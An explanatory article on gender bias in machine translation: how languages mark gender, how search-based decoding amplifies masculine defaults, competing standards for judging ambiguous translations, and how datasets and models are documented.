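# Gender bias in machine translation: what engineering can fix and what needs other kinds of expertise

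## How gender enters machine translation

Machine translation (MT) is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another. Languages differ in how much they reveal about a person's gender, so an MT system often has to add a "he" or "she", or a masculine or feminine ending, that the original doesn't specify. For example, the Finnish sentences "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" mean that someone is a doctor and someone is a nurse, but they don't give either person's gender because "hän" covers both "he" and "she". *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 20 February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate both translated them as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although any other combination of the two pronouns would have been just as faithful to the Finnish.

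Researchers call a consistent pattern of such choices gender bias. Some of the choices follow stereotypes, as with the nurse. Others reflect the masculine default, the tendency to use masculine forms when gender is unknown, and sometimes even when the text makes clear that the person is a woman.

Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, brought the problem to wide notice. In a column for *Nature*, Schiebinger (2014) recalled giving interviews to Spanish newspapers in Madrid and later running the text through Google Translate, which repeatedly called her "he". In the summer of 2012, she invited Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop at Harvard. They listened for about 20 minutes, she wrote, and then said, "We can fix that!" She welcomed the offer but thought constant retrofitting for women was a poor way to work. She wanted researchers to consider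 gender from the moment they set their priorities. In a later interview with Mètode (*Interview with Londa Schiebinger*), she said that the people at Google had been unaware of the problem and that the fix was "still coming".

Schiebinger's explanation was that "he" is more common on the web than "she". This is correct but incomplete. How that difference leads to a wrong or lopsided translation depends on the two languages and on how the system chooses words based on probabilities.

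### How languages mark gender

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, mark gender only in a few basic words, such as Finnish "sisko" (sister) and "veli" (brother). Languages in the second group, such as English and Danish, also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs change form to agree with it. "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" both become "O iyi bir arkadaş" in Turkish. In Spanish they are "Él es un buen amigo" and "Ella es una buena amiga", where every word except the verb changes.

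Unlike English, which has "he" and "she", most languages do not mark gender in their personal pronouns. Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, found no gender distinction in the personal pronouns of 254 out of 378 languages. English is one of 61 that make the distinction only in the third person singular.

A genderless language can still convey gender. Basque has neutral pronouns and its nouns have no gender, but *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) identifies gender cues in kinship terms, first names (Aitor is usually a man, Ane a woman) and the job titles "andereño" (a female schoolteacher) and "maisu" (a male one).

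A given translation therefore depends on whether the source text reveals the gender of the people it mentions. A source is ambiguous if it neither states nor implies a person's gender. "The professor helped the kid" is ambiguous about both people, and a Spanish translation has to choose between "profesor" and "profesora" and between "niño" and "niña". Human translators face the same difficulty. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and the novel's translators into five languages with grammatical gender each made the cook a man or a woman.

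When the gender in a source sentence is ambiguous, a translation can use either gender without being wrong, so the bias only shows over many sentences. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) lists ten Hungarian sentences that all begin with the gender-neutral pronoun "ő". Google Translate used "she" in the sentences about being beautiful, sewing, cooking and raising a child, and "he" in those about being clever, reading, doing research and making a lot of money.

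When the source does state a person's gender, a wrong gendered form is a mistranslation. In Vanmassenhove's example, Google Translate turned "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into the Dutch "mijn man is kleuterjuf", which uses a word for a woman who teaches small children. Newer systems make the same kind of error. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows Italian output from ChatGPT, dated September 2025, in which a housekeeper referred to as "he" in the English became "la governante" (feminine), and a farmer referred to as "she" became "il contadino" (masculine). Such errors are called misgendering because they refer to a person with gendered words that do not match that person's gender.

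Whether a person's gender is ambiguous can depend on how much text a system receives. A sentence that is ambiguous alone may follow one that identifies the person as a woman. Yet 118 of the 133 papers that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed in 2025 dealt with translation one sentence at a time, which leaves out this context.

### How a system picks a form

A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network built for translation and trained on sentence pairs in two languages. A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can translate on request. Developers train it mostly on monolingual text and often tune it afterwards on examples of instructions and good responses. An NMT system usually has two parts, an encoder that converts the source sentence into numbers and a decoder that produces the translation. Most LLMs have only a decoder, and the source sentence is part of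 the text that the model continues.

The two produce words in much the same way. The network operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the source sentence and the tokens already written to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure then selects one. It may take the most likely token each time (greedy search), extend several promising partial sentences and return the one with the highest overall probability (beam search), or draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The system adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation. In Italian the article comes before the noun, so "il" or "la" often settles a person's gender before the job title appears.

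Vanmassenhove gives the example of the English word "teacher", which can be translated into French as "enseignant" (masculine) or "enseignante" (feminine). If the training text contains more masculine forms, "enseignant" will have the higher probability whenever the context gives no reason to prefer "enseignante".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network assigns the masculine form a probability of 70% and the feminine form 30%. Sampling from these probabilities would produce the masculine form about 70 times in 100, but a search for the most likely output produces it every time. The output is therefore more skewed than the data, even if the network's estimate of the data was accurate.

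Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured this effect in translation from German into English. To compare search and sampling at equal overall quality, as scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, they had to weaken search, which scores much higher. They gave the beam-search system only a third of one pass through the training data and trained the sampling system fully. Sampling recovered 35% of the cases of "she" in the human translations, while beam search recovered 4%. Some of that gap may come from the reduced training rather than from search, but their fully trained models showed the same pattern. Translation into German helps to isolate the cause. There, beam search favoured "sie", which is the more common pronoun because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she". Search amplifies whatever is frequent, and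 in most data the frequent form is masculine. Developers have a good reason to accept this, because search raised the fully trained model's score by 14 BLEU points.

In a 2021 experiment that points in the same direction, Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained translation models and then had them translate their own training data. The masculine singular "président", already the most common form of the French word, became even more common in the translations. The feminine plural "présidentes" became rarer and disappeared from some models' output.

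LLMs still tend to default to masculine forms. Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in a set of English test sentences and checked the gender of the job titles in the Italian translations. The general-purpose model Llama 2 produced masculine forms about 85% of the time, and a related model tuned on translation instructions did so about 75% of the time. Later models are not necessarily better. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) reports a masculine share of 89% to 93% for TowerPlus, a translation-tuned LLM, even though it used gender cues better than any other model in the comparison.

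The models' masculine default can explain that last result. A "she" in the source raises the probability of the feminine form, but a model produces that form only if the increase is large enough to overtake the masculine one. Manna and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' attention weights, which govern how much each token contributes to the next one. In sentences that the models translated correctly, feminine pronouns received more attention than masculine ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model departs from its masculine default only when the context actively supports doing so, but they warn that attention patterns are correlations and do not prove what caused the output.

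### Three origins of the bias

The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues divides bias into pre-existing, technical and emergent, following the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. The survey treats these categories as parts of a continuum, and real cases overlap.

Pre-existing bias enters the data from society and ordinary language use. Women spoke only about 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates that developers have often used to train MT systems. People also write "woman doctor" far more often than "male doctor", which treats "doctor" alone as masculine. Such bias can appear in translation, as in Vanmassenhove's French example, where "you are beautiful" becomes "tu es belle", addressed to a woman, and "you are smart" becomes "tu es intelligent", addressed to a man.

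The Basque study tested fairly directly whether this kind of bias only mirrors the world, and found a poor match. Murillo and colleagues had a range of systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate neutral Basque job titles into Spanish and French, and compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country. The correlation between the gender of the translations and the gender of the workforce reached 0.49 for GPT-5 in Spanish, but was lower for most systems. All the systems favoured masculine forms, and the job they most consistently made masculine was housekeeper, where 96.5% of the workers are women. Murillo and colleagues attribute the surplus of masculine forms to the grammar of Spanish and French, in which the masculine is the unmarked form and also the more frequent one.

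Technical bias comes from design decisions, such as the choice of search procedure and the way words are split. Systems tend to keep frequent words whole and break rare ones into pieces, and feminine forms are usually rarer. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, in *How to Split*, give the example of the Italian for "described", where the masculine "descritto" is split into two pieces (des-critto) and the feminine "descritta" into three (des-crit-ta). They built speech translation systems into Italian and French that differed only in the splitting method. The standard method did well on overall quality, while splitting every word into single letters gave the lowest overall quality but the best gender accuracy.

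Rare words are split into more pieces, but they have other disadvantages too, so the splitting itself may not be what harms translation. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) studied text translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They confirmed that feminine job titles break into more pieces than masculine ones. Once they accounted for how often each form occurred in the training data, the number of pieces no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. Adding the job titles to the vocabulary as whole words gave no consistent improvement. Their lists held only 45 to 67 pairs of job titles per language, so they could have missed a small effect. Still, splitting looks more like a symptom of rarity than a major cause of bias, and the evidence for a technical origin is firmer for search.

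Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting, or with expectations, that its builders did not plan for. For years Google Translate translated the English word "professor" into Italian only as the masculine "professore". Public attitudes to such defaults changed, and in 2018 Google began to show the feminine "professoressa" as well. Bias can also emerge when the users differ from those the designers planned for. For example, a woman translating her own biography may have to correct masculine forms by hand if the designers never tested the system on women's biographies.

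### Neutral wording and new forms

Choosing between masculine and feminine leaves out people who are neither, and it forces a gender into many texts that do not need one. Gender-neutral wording avoids the choice. English writers can use the singular "they", or "firefighter" instead of "fireman". French writers can refer to teachers as "le personnel enseignant" (the teaching staff). The European Parliament and the American Psychological Association have published guidance on gender-neutral language.

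Some speakers want a form that is visibly their own and have coined neopronouns, such as "xe" in English. In languages with grammatical gender, speakers also need new word endings, called neomorphemes, such as -ə in Italian or -e in Spanish. The Spanish sentence about the good friend then becomes "Elle es une buene amigue", with a new form in every word except the verb. Acceptance varies, and the Real Academia Española, which sets norms for Spanish, has rejected non-binary innovations for official use and defends the masculine as a form that covers everyone.

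The "présidentes" problem is worse for these forms. They are scarce in the training text, so an MT system gives them a low probability and will seldom produce them when it searches for the most likely output. Balancing the masculine and feminine examples would not help, because it adds no neutral ones. Users of an LLM can at least ask for a neutral translation in the prompt, but they need to know which neutral form their readers will accept.

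## Deciding what counts as a biased translation

Before gender bias in a translation system can be reduced, someone has to write down which translations are wrong, whom they harm and why. This is easy when the output contradicts the source. When the source leaves gender ambiguous, either gender is a faithful translation, so an objection to one of them has to be based on something other than accuracy.

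### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually start from the harm a translation does. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or leaves it out. Allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of a resource or a worse service. A typical allocative case is a recruitment system that learns only from men's records and then ranks equally qualified women lower.

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues divide the representational harms of machine translation into under-representation and stereotyping. A system under-represents women if it turns most of the women in a text into men, and it under-represents non-binary people if it has no neutral forms. It stereotypes if it makes the lecturers men and the teachers women. Translation can also misrepresent the writer of a text. The survey describes an experiment in which Dirk Hovy and colleagues machine-translated online reviews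 and had classifiers guess the writers' age and gender from the result. The translations made the writers sound older and more male.

Allocative harm in MT mostly means worse service. For example, a woman who has to correct the masculine forms in her translated biography spends time that a male colleague does not. Savoldi and colleagues point out that a translation service is itself a resource, so a single wrong gender ending can cause both allocative and representational harm. Researchers can show the first by timing how long each group spends on corrections, but to show the second they need to argue why the portrayal matters.

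### Undefined bias and the bias statement

Many researchers have skipped that argument. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes MT. They sorted each paper by the harm that motivated it and by the harm its technique measured or reduced, and the two often didn't match. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four offered a technique for dealing with it. In 32% of the papers they found no apparent ethical concern; many of these were concerned only with system performance.

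Only eight of the papers dealt with MT, and even those defined bias differently. Cho and colleagues objected to systems that replace a gender-neutral pronoun with a gendered one, partly because this might offend users. Stanovsky and colleagues objected to systems that rely on stereotypes irrelevant to the task. A developer could meet the second objection by making a system translate every "she" in the source as feminine, but this would not address the first.

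Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers say which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They also recommend treating representational harm as harmful in its own right. Some papers had justified work on stereotypes by imagining a later effect, such as unfair filtering of job applications, that nobody had measured. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to draw on work from other fields about how language and social hierarchies are related, and warn that without it they risk measuring only what is convenient.

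When the source states a person's gender, a developer can fairly call a wrong "he" an error without any social theory. For example, one of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues quote for its lack of ethical reasoning says roughly that translations are better for sentences about men. When the source is ambiguous, "he" is not an error, so the developer has to give a reason for calling it biased.

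In 2020, the Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP began asking authors to give such a reason in a "bias statement". *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021) explains that reviewers with a background in the humanities or social sciences commented on each one. The paper's example of a bad statement says only that biased word representations can lead to biased systems and "contribute to social injustice". Its example of a good one says that systems which treat gender as fixed and binary are harmful because they erase or exclude non-binary and transgender people. The paper adds that researchers can use the statement to check whether a method reduces the harm they set out to reduce.

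The requirement was still in force for the 2025 meeting, according to GeBNLP's *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*. The *Call for Papers* for the 2026 meeting (Basta, 2026) encouraged authors to go beyond binary definitions of gender but did not mention a bias statement.

Suppose that a university machine-translates its staff biographies from English into Italian. Its bias statement might read:

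> The system should describe people as they wish. A translation is biased if it contradicts the gender given in the biography or the person's own instructions, or if it assigns a gender when neither gives one. Both errors misrepresent staff to students, colleagues and future employers. Most of the errors use masculine forms, so women and non-binary staff spend more time getting them corrected. Masculine defaults also make senior women seem rarer across the website than they are. The university considers these effects wrong because staff should have the final say in how their employer describes them, and because a person's job does not justify assuming their gender. When the gender is unknown, the system should use neutral wording or ask.

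A reader can disagree with any sentence in this draft, and a tester can count violations of it. It also suits the university, which can email the person concerned, whereas a publisher commissioning a new translation of *Rebecca* can't ask the cook, who is a fictional character.

### Matching labour statistics

Many systems have to produce a gendered form without asking anyone, and researchers disagree about what a good guess would be. One standard compares the output with employment figures. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, assumed that a translation tool "should reflect at most the inequality existent in society". They put 1,019 job titles into simple sentences in 12 languages that can leave gender out, then ran them through Google Translate in April 2018. The English output had a male pronoun 59% of the time and a female one 12% of the time,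 although women made up about 41% of the workers in those occupations. (The remaining sentences had a neutral pronoun or none that the researchers could identify.)

This standard is appealing because it separates what the system adds from what society already contains, and anyone can check the figures. But the result depends on which society's figures are used. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate to turn 742 Hungarian job titles into English sentences with "he" or "she". A pronoun counted as wrong if it did not match the gender of most workers in that job. The error rate was 35% by the Hungarian census and 44% by American statistics, though the American figures covered fewer occupations.

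Farkas and Németh also tried a third standard, a survey of 1,000 Hungarians on how masculine or feminine they considered 100 of the jobs. Of the pronouns, 20% conflicted with these opinions and 30% with the census, so the output was closer to what people believed about jobs than to who did them. Under a standard based on belief, the system would therefore have scored better for repeating stereotypes.

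A translation that fits employment statistics may still be biased. *Gender bias in machine learning* uses British employment figures to classify bias by its likely source. In 2023, men made up 98% of plumbers and heating engineers and 56% of university teachers. The study classes a masculine translation of "the professor" as stereotypical bias. It classes a masculine "plumber" as under-representational bias, because that choice reflects how few women work in the trade and appear in texts about it.

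### Should a translator mirror society or improve on it?

Farkas and Németh defend employment figures as a benchmark, arguing that an uneven output "only reflects the social world". They define machine bias as the amplification of existing segregation between occupations. The same reasoning supports the stronger claim that a collection of texts is not biased if it accurately records how people live and write, and that a developer who evens it out makes it biased, even with good intentions. On this view, someone who dislikes how a community uses language should persuade its members to write differently rather than change the translation system.

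One reply is that a widely used translation system shapes language whether or not its designers want it to. Keeping the existing pattern is also a decision, so designers might as well choose a pattern that does some good. This reply assumes that people can agree on which influence is good. It also assumes that less sexist software makes people less sexist, which is not well established.

A more modest and seemingly stronger reply is that an employment figure describes a group, while a translated sentence usually describes one person. Knowing that 30% of the people in a job are women helps very little in determining whether the person in a particular sentence is a woman. Accurate employment data would not solve this, because the source text doesn't specify that person's gender.

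### Splitting evenly, and a worked example

The main alternative is to use masculine and feminine forms equally often. An even split doesn't link any job to a gender, and it requires no census data. But it has to hold within each occupation, because a system that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could still produce equal totals.

An invented example shows how these standards affect individuals. Each of 1,000 ambiguous sentences is about a different person in the same job. There are 300 women and 700 men, but each person's gender can't be determined from the text. The table gives the results of three rules, with averages for the two random ones.

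| Rule | Feminine translations | Women misgendered | Men misgendered | Total misgendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Random, 30% feminine | 300 | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Random, 50% feminine | 500 | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The second rule matches the workforce's gender balance exactly but misgenders 120 more people than the first, because it gives most of the feminine forms to men and masculine forms to 70% of the women. The even split gives women and men the same one-in-two chance of a correct form, but it makes the most mistakes. Always using the masculine makes the fewest mistakes, and all of them affect women.

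If women are a minority share *p* of the people in a job, and a system picks the feminine form at random with probability *q*, the share of people it misgenders is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). Because *p* is below one half, every increase in *q* adds errors, so a developer who only wants to minimise the number of mistakes will always choose the masculine form. Anyone who objects to that result has to care about who is misgendered or about the picture the translations give as a whole.

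The choice of standard also affects how biased the first rule looks. Farkas and Németh compare a system with the best possible translator that always gives the same answer for the same job. For a job in which 60% of workers are women, "she" gets 40 error points because it leaves out 40% of the workers, and "he" gets 60. The bias score of "he" is its excess over the best result, divided by the best result: (60 − 40)/40, or 0.5. In the invented example, always choosing the masculine gives the best result, so that rule scores zero even though it leaves out all 300 women.

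### What current systems do

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) compares the same translations with both an even gender split and labour data. Its score for each gender is the observed share minus the expected share, divided by the expected share. A masculine score of 1 means the system produced twice as many masculine forms as expected. In the invented example, the always-masculine rule would score 1 against an even split and about 0.43 against the workforce.

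The researchers first searched more than 250,000 real texts for ambiguous job titles, but the results covered only 43 of the 436 groups in the international classification of occupations, so they had an LLM write the texts instead. Experts in gender studies, social policy and sociology checked these texts and removed any in which the job title was not ambiguous. This left 9,805 English texts covering all 436 groups. Six systems translated them into French and Greek, and the researchers compared the output with an even gender split and with labour surveys from France and Greece.

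All six systems produced too many masculine forms by both standards. Google Translate's French output scored 0.92 against an even split and 0.89 against the labour data. Its Greek output scored 0.97 and 0.72. The larger of two versions of NLLB, Meta's open translation model, was the least masculine system, scoring 0.66 and 0.63 in French and 0.58 and 0.38 in Greek. The French scores differ little between the two standards because the French labour figures, averaged over these texts, are close to half men and half women.

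The choice of standard matters more for single occupations. The systems usually produced feminine forms for nurses and midwives, which matches the workforce but not an even split. Some results match neither. In French, most systems produced masculine forms for secretaries more than 80% of the time. Women made up over 90% of that occupational group in France in 2023, so this output can't be defended as a reflection of society.

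On average, the systems also used the same gender in every text for 293 of the 436 occupations, whatever the rest of the text was about. Their choices tracked stereotypes slightly more closely than employment figures. That comparison relied on 1975 ratings of jobs, but it agrees with what Farkas and Németh found using their own survey.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues excluded translations that left gender unspecified from their score, because labour statistics have no neutral category. These were fewer than 15% of the total. If a system learned to write neutrally most of the time, the score would reflect only the minority of its translations that were gendered.

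### Staying neutral or showing every form

Neutral wording would misgender none of the 1,000 people. Prates and colleagues already considered it a valid aim for translation into English, where "they" is available. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translation data, goes further and treats adding a gender to an ambiguous source as a bias in itself. Both models tested there added masculine forms much more often than feminine ones.

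Neutrality is harder in French and Greek. Some Greek job titles have one form for everyone, but the article before them usually shows a gender. Readers may also assume a gender when the word is neutral. Savoldi and colleagues report that Danish speakers tend to refer to judges in general as "han" (he), although "dommer" (judge) is a neutral word. A neutral form can also be unwelcome. For example, a woman who has fought for the title "professoressa" may not want to be called "a member of the teaching staff".

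A carelessly designed test can count masculine defaults as neutral translations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) describes a test set in which the correct answer for people of ambiguous gender was mostly "neutral". The software that identified grammatical gender labelled Russian masculine forms as neutral, so a translation system could improve its score by choosing the masculine.

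Under another standard, the system should show every valid form and let the user decide. This makes clear that the source doesn't specify gender, and it works well for one person in one sentence. But the number of versions doubles with each additional person, so a text about ten people of unknown gender has 1,024 combinations of masculine and feminine. Subtitles and automatically translated web pages usually have room for only one version.

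### Following the convention of the target language

The remaining standard is to write what a competent writer of the target language would write. In Spanish or French, this has traditionally meant the masculine for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender, so the Spanish "los profesores" can cover a whole department. Readers know the convention, and its defenders say that it implies nothing about anyone's gender. That defence is weaker for an individual, since "el profesor" above a photograph of a woman looks like a mistake.

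Conventions also change, and this one is publicly disputed. Blodgett and colleagues explain that supporters of gender-inclusive language hope more equal wording will lead to more equal social standing. Supporters also point to experiments in which people who read a masculine generic tended to think of men. Opponents, including the Real Academia Española, answer that the grammatical masculine already includes everyone. Other common objections are that asterisks and dots inside words are hard to read, and that authorities should not impose forms that most speakers don't use.

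Public bodies disagree about inclusive wording. The United Nations and the European Parliament recommend it to their staff, while several governments restrict it in different ways. In November 2017 the French prime minister told ministries to avoid forms such as "candidat·e·s" in official texts, but to use feminine titles for women in office and "le candidat ou la candidate" in recruitment notices. In April 2024 Bavaria banned gender asterisks and similar signs inside words in its public offices, schools and universities, but still allowed paired forms and neutral nouns. Brazil's plain-language law of November 2025 prohibits public bodies from using new gender endings.

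None of these three rules requires a masculine title for a woman whose gender is known, so they leave most of the university's bias statement intact. They mainly limit what a system may do for non-binary people and people of unknown gender. Argentina's government went further in February 2024, when it told the national administration to drop unnecessary feminine forms as well as the new endings. A UN office might therefore want "the delegates" translated into Spanish as "los delegados y las delegadas", while an Argentine ministry would want only "los delegados". A developer who relies on convention has to name the style guide the system follows and give its date.

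## Documenting the data a system learns from

A team that has chosen a standard still has to find out how far its training text departs from that standard. Few teams know, because they usually train on text that other people collected, often years earlier and for other purposes. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several kinds of documents that describe a dataset or model to its next user.

### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

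A datasheet is a structured document that describes a dataset's origin, contents, collection, known skews and intended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions for dataset creators fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Some bear directly on gender, including whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as by age or gender, how large each one is, and which tasks the data should not be used for.

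The dataset's creators answer the questions, and Gebru and colleagues want them to read the full list before collecting any data, while a troubling answer can still change the plan. The researchers oppose automating the process because it is meant to make people think about what they are doing. They tested early versions of the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were likely to avoid questions on law and ethics that had their own section, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

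Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed the data statement specifically for language data. Its writer explains why the dataset includes its texts, which variety of the language they represent, and in what situation people spoke or wrote them. The writer also describes the speakers and the annotators (the people who labelled the data), including their gender. The current template, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), has separate headings for limitations and for older datasets included in a new one. The second heading suits MT because a training corpus often combines earlier corpora.

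In slides for a talk, Bender (2020) distinguished gaps in training data, which affect where people can appropriately use a system, from gaps in test data, which affect what anyone can claim about its performance. MT developers therefore need a separate statement for each dataset, since they can't use a test set with no women engineers to check how the system translates references to them.

A model card is a description of a trained model, written by its developers. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed one or two pages in nine sections, including intended uses, test results and ethical considerations. They mainly asked for separate results for each group of people, and for combinations such as gender and age. A card for a translation model might give its accuracy for feminine and masculine job titles separately. They asked for much less about training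 data. They accepted that a full description "may not be possible to provide in practice" and suggested a minimum, such as how the data is distributed across groups. A developer can therefore follow their template and still leave readers with little idea of what the model learned from.

### A datasheet for translation data

*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues, 2020) reported that no MT dataset had a completed datasheet at the time. Many widely used corpora had no documentation at all, so the researchers rewrote the template for people who use a dataset but did not create it. They also opened an online repository to which anyone could contribute a datasheet.

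They removed the questions that a user usually can't answer, such as how and when people collected the text, who did the work and what they earned, and everything about cleaning and labelling. They replaced these with an open invitation to add any known details, and merged the three questions on subpopulations, identifiable individuals and sensitive information into one.

Omitting some answers makes a data sheet much easier to complete, but some of those answers matter for gender. For example, cleaning a corpus by discarding sentences with rare words would remove more feminine job titles than masculine ones, and a user who had only the cleaned version could not tell.

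The new questions fit translation better. The writer has to provide any evidence that the data is biased, for example in relation to gender, say whether anyone has verified that it doesn't entrench unfair biases, and consider whether any use of it could "communicate a false reality". The writer also has to say whether the dataset covers its languages equally, which matters because a language with less text supplies fewer examples of its feminine forms.

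The template also includes a question about what percentage of the data is synthetic (machine-produced). Developers sometimes add machine translations to their training text, so a corpus with a large synthetic share may already reflect another system's bias, including the loss of rare forms such as "présidentes".

Costa-jussà and colleagues filled in the template for Europarl, the collection of European Parliament debates, and last reviewed their answers in May 2020. They reported no synthetic data. On language balance, they noted that the French–English part has more than a million sentence pairs and the Greek–English part fewer than 450,000. They answered the question about evidence of bias with "Apparently, there is not", but added that political speeches might bring in biases of their own. They treated gender as a problem that arises in translation, warning under another heading that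 a system may have to add a gender that the source sentence doesn't give.

Women spoke only about 30% of the sentences in Europarl. Its datasheet lists speakers' names among the information in the corpus, so a user could have estimated the figure, but the datasheet's answer on subpopulations is that the corpus does not identify any. The template is partly to blame, because it includes a question about whether there is evidence but no instruction to look for it.

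The researchers were franker about bias in general in their second sheet, which covers a corpus of political and economic commentary from the website Project Syndicate. They wrote that nobody had checked the text and that all its biases would be present in systems built on it, but they did not mention gender in their answer on evidence of bias. They named no task for which people should avoid either corpus.

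### What a word count adds

An audit published in 2021 shows how users of a dataset can learn about its contents by counting words. The researchers examined an English–German corpus of 17.2 million sentence pairs, assembled from data for the 2019 news translation task at WMT, an annual MT conference. The text ranges from web pages to translations of the Bible. The researchers calculated that one person checking all 34.5 million sentences by hand, at five seconds each, would need five and a half years without a break, so they took a random 5%, about 870,000 sentences in each language. They searched this sample with Sketch Engine, a program that counts words and lists the words that occur near them.

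The masculine "Arzt" (doctor) was 38 times as common as its feminine form, "Ärztin". Women made up 45.5% of doctors in Germany in 2014, so the masculine would have been only 1.2 times as common if the two forms had matched the workforce. The words for architects, engineers, physicists and politicians showed a similar pattern, while the feminine form was more common for nurses. The masculine was also more common for teachers and salespeople, even though people tend to associate those jobs with women.

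The ratio of 38 masculine forms to 1 feminine form is a misleading measure of how many women doctors appear in the corpus, because German writers often use "Arzt" for any doctor, as in advice to see one. The researchers attribute most of the masculine forms to this general use. The ratio is more informative about what a translation system learns, because the system is trained on "Arzt" paired with "doctor" each time, whatever the writer meant.

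Other findings would not appear in a simple ratio. The word "girl" occurred largely in sexualised contexts, near words such as "naked" and "hot", probably because of the web pages in the corpus. A corpus could have this problem even if it mentioned girls and boys equally often. "Wife" appeared alongside archaic vocabulary from the Bible.

Counting also takes some knowledge of the languages. "Frau" was almost twice as common in the German text as "woman" was in the English, but "Frau" also means "wife" and "Mrs", so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the German text mentions more women. The English text had "Mrs" for 24% of the occurrences of "Frau" and "woman" for only 20%. In forms of address such as "Frau Kommissarin", which becomes "commissioner", the English loses the gender.

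A short datasheet entry for this corpus, using some of the questions from the two templates in simplified form, might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the dataset contain? | 17.2 million English–German sentence pairs from the 2019 WMT news task, including web pages and translations of the Bible. |
| Is there evidence of gender bias? | Yes. In a random 5% sample, "Arzt" is 38 times as common as "Ärztin". Women made up 45.5% of doctors in Germany in 2014. |
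| What are the limits of this evidence? | The figure counts words, not people. "Arzt" often means a doctor of any gender. The texts come from many periods, and the employment figure from one year. |
| Are the gender shares of the writers known? | No. The audit did not cover them. |
| Is any of the text synthetic? | Unknown. The web pages may include machine translations. |
| Could a use of the data communicate a false reality? | Yes. A system trained on it may turn doctors of unknown gender into men. |
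| Which uses need extra care? | Translating texts about individual doctors into German. Someone should check the gendered forms. |

This entry gives a developer more to act on than "Apparently, there is not." With a similar count for a second corpus, the developer could choose between the two or decide which job titles to test first. Another team could draw its own sample, repeat the count and dispute the result. Publishing the entry doesn't change the 38 to 1 ratio, which would take separate engineering work with its own drawbacks.

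The entry also depends on the standard chosen for comparison, here the workforce. A careful writer reports the count separately from the comparison, so readers who disagree with the standard can still use the count.

### How much developers document

The largest studies of whether people write such entries use data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, each with a page for a "card" describing it. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 and found that only 31% had a card with anything written on it.

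Popular datasets were much better documented. The 31% of datasets with documentation accounted for 95% of all downloads, and 86 of the 100 most downloaded cards had text in all five recommended sections. Even in those 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Some developers use that section well. In one card quoted by Yang and colleagues, the developers report that women made up less than half of the speakers in most of the dataset's languages, the kind of information missing from the Europarl sheet.

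Dataset cards that look complete can still lack information that matters for gender bias. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), researchers coded 321 dataset cards by hand. More than half of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards. The subsection on the source of the data had content in 18%. Without that information, a user can't estimate how much of the text women wrote or spoke.

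Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 74% of these cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Of the limitations sections, 30% discussed problems with the data, or about one card in 20 overall. The researchers identified sections by keyword, so they may have missed some with unusual headings. When developers reported test results, they tended to give one figure for a whole test set, without the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

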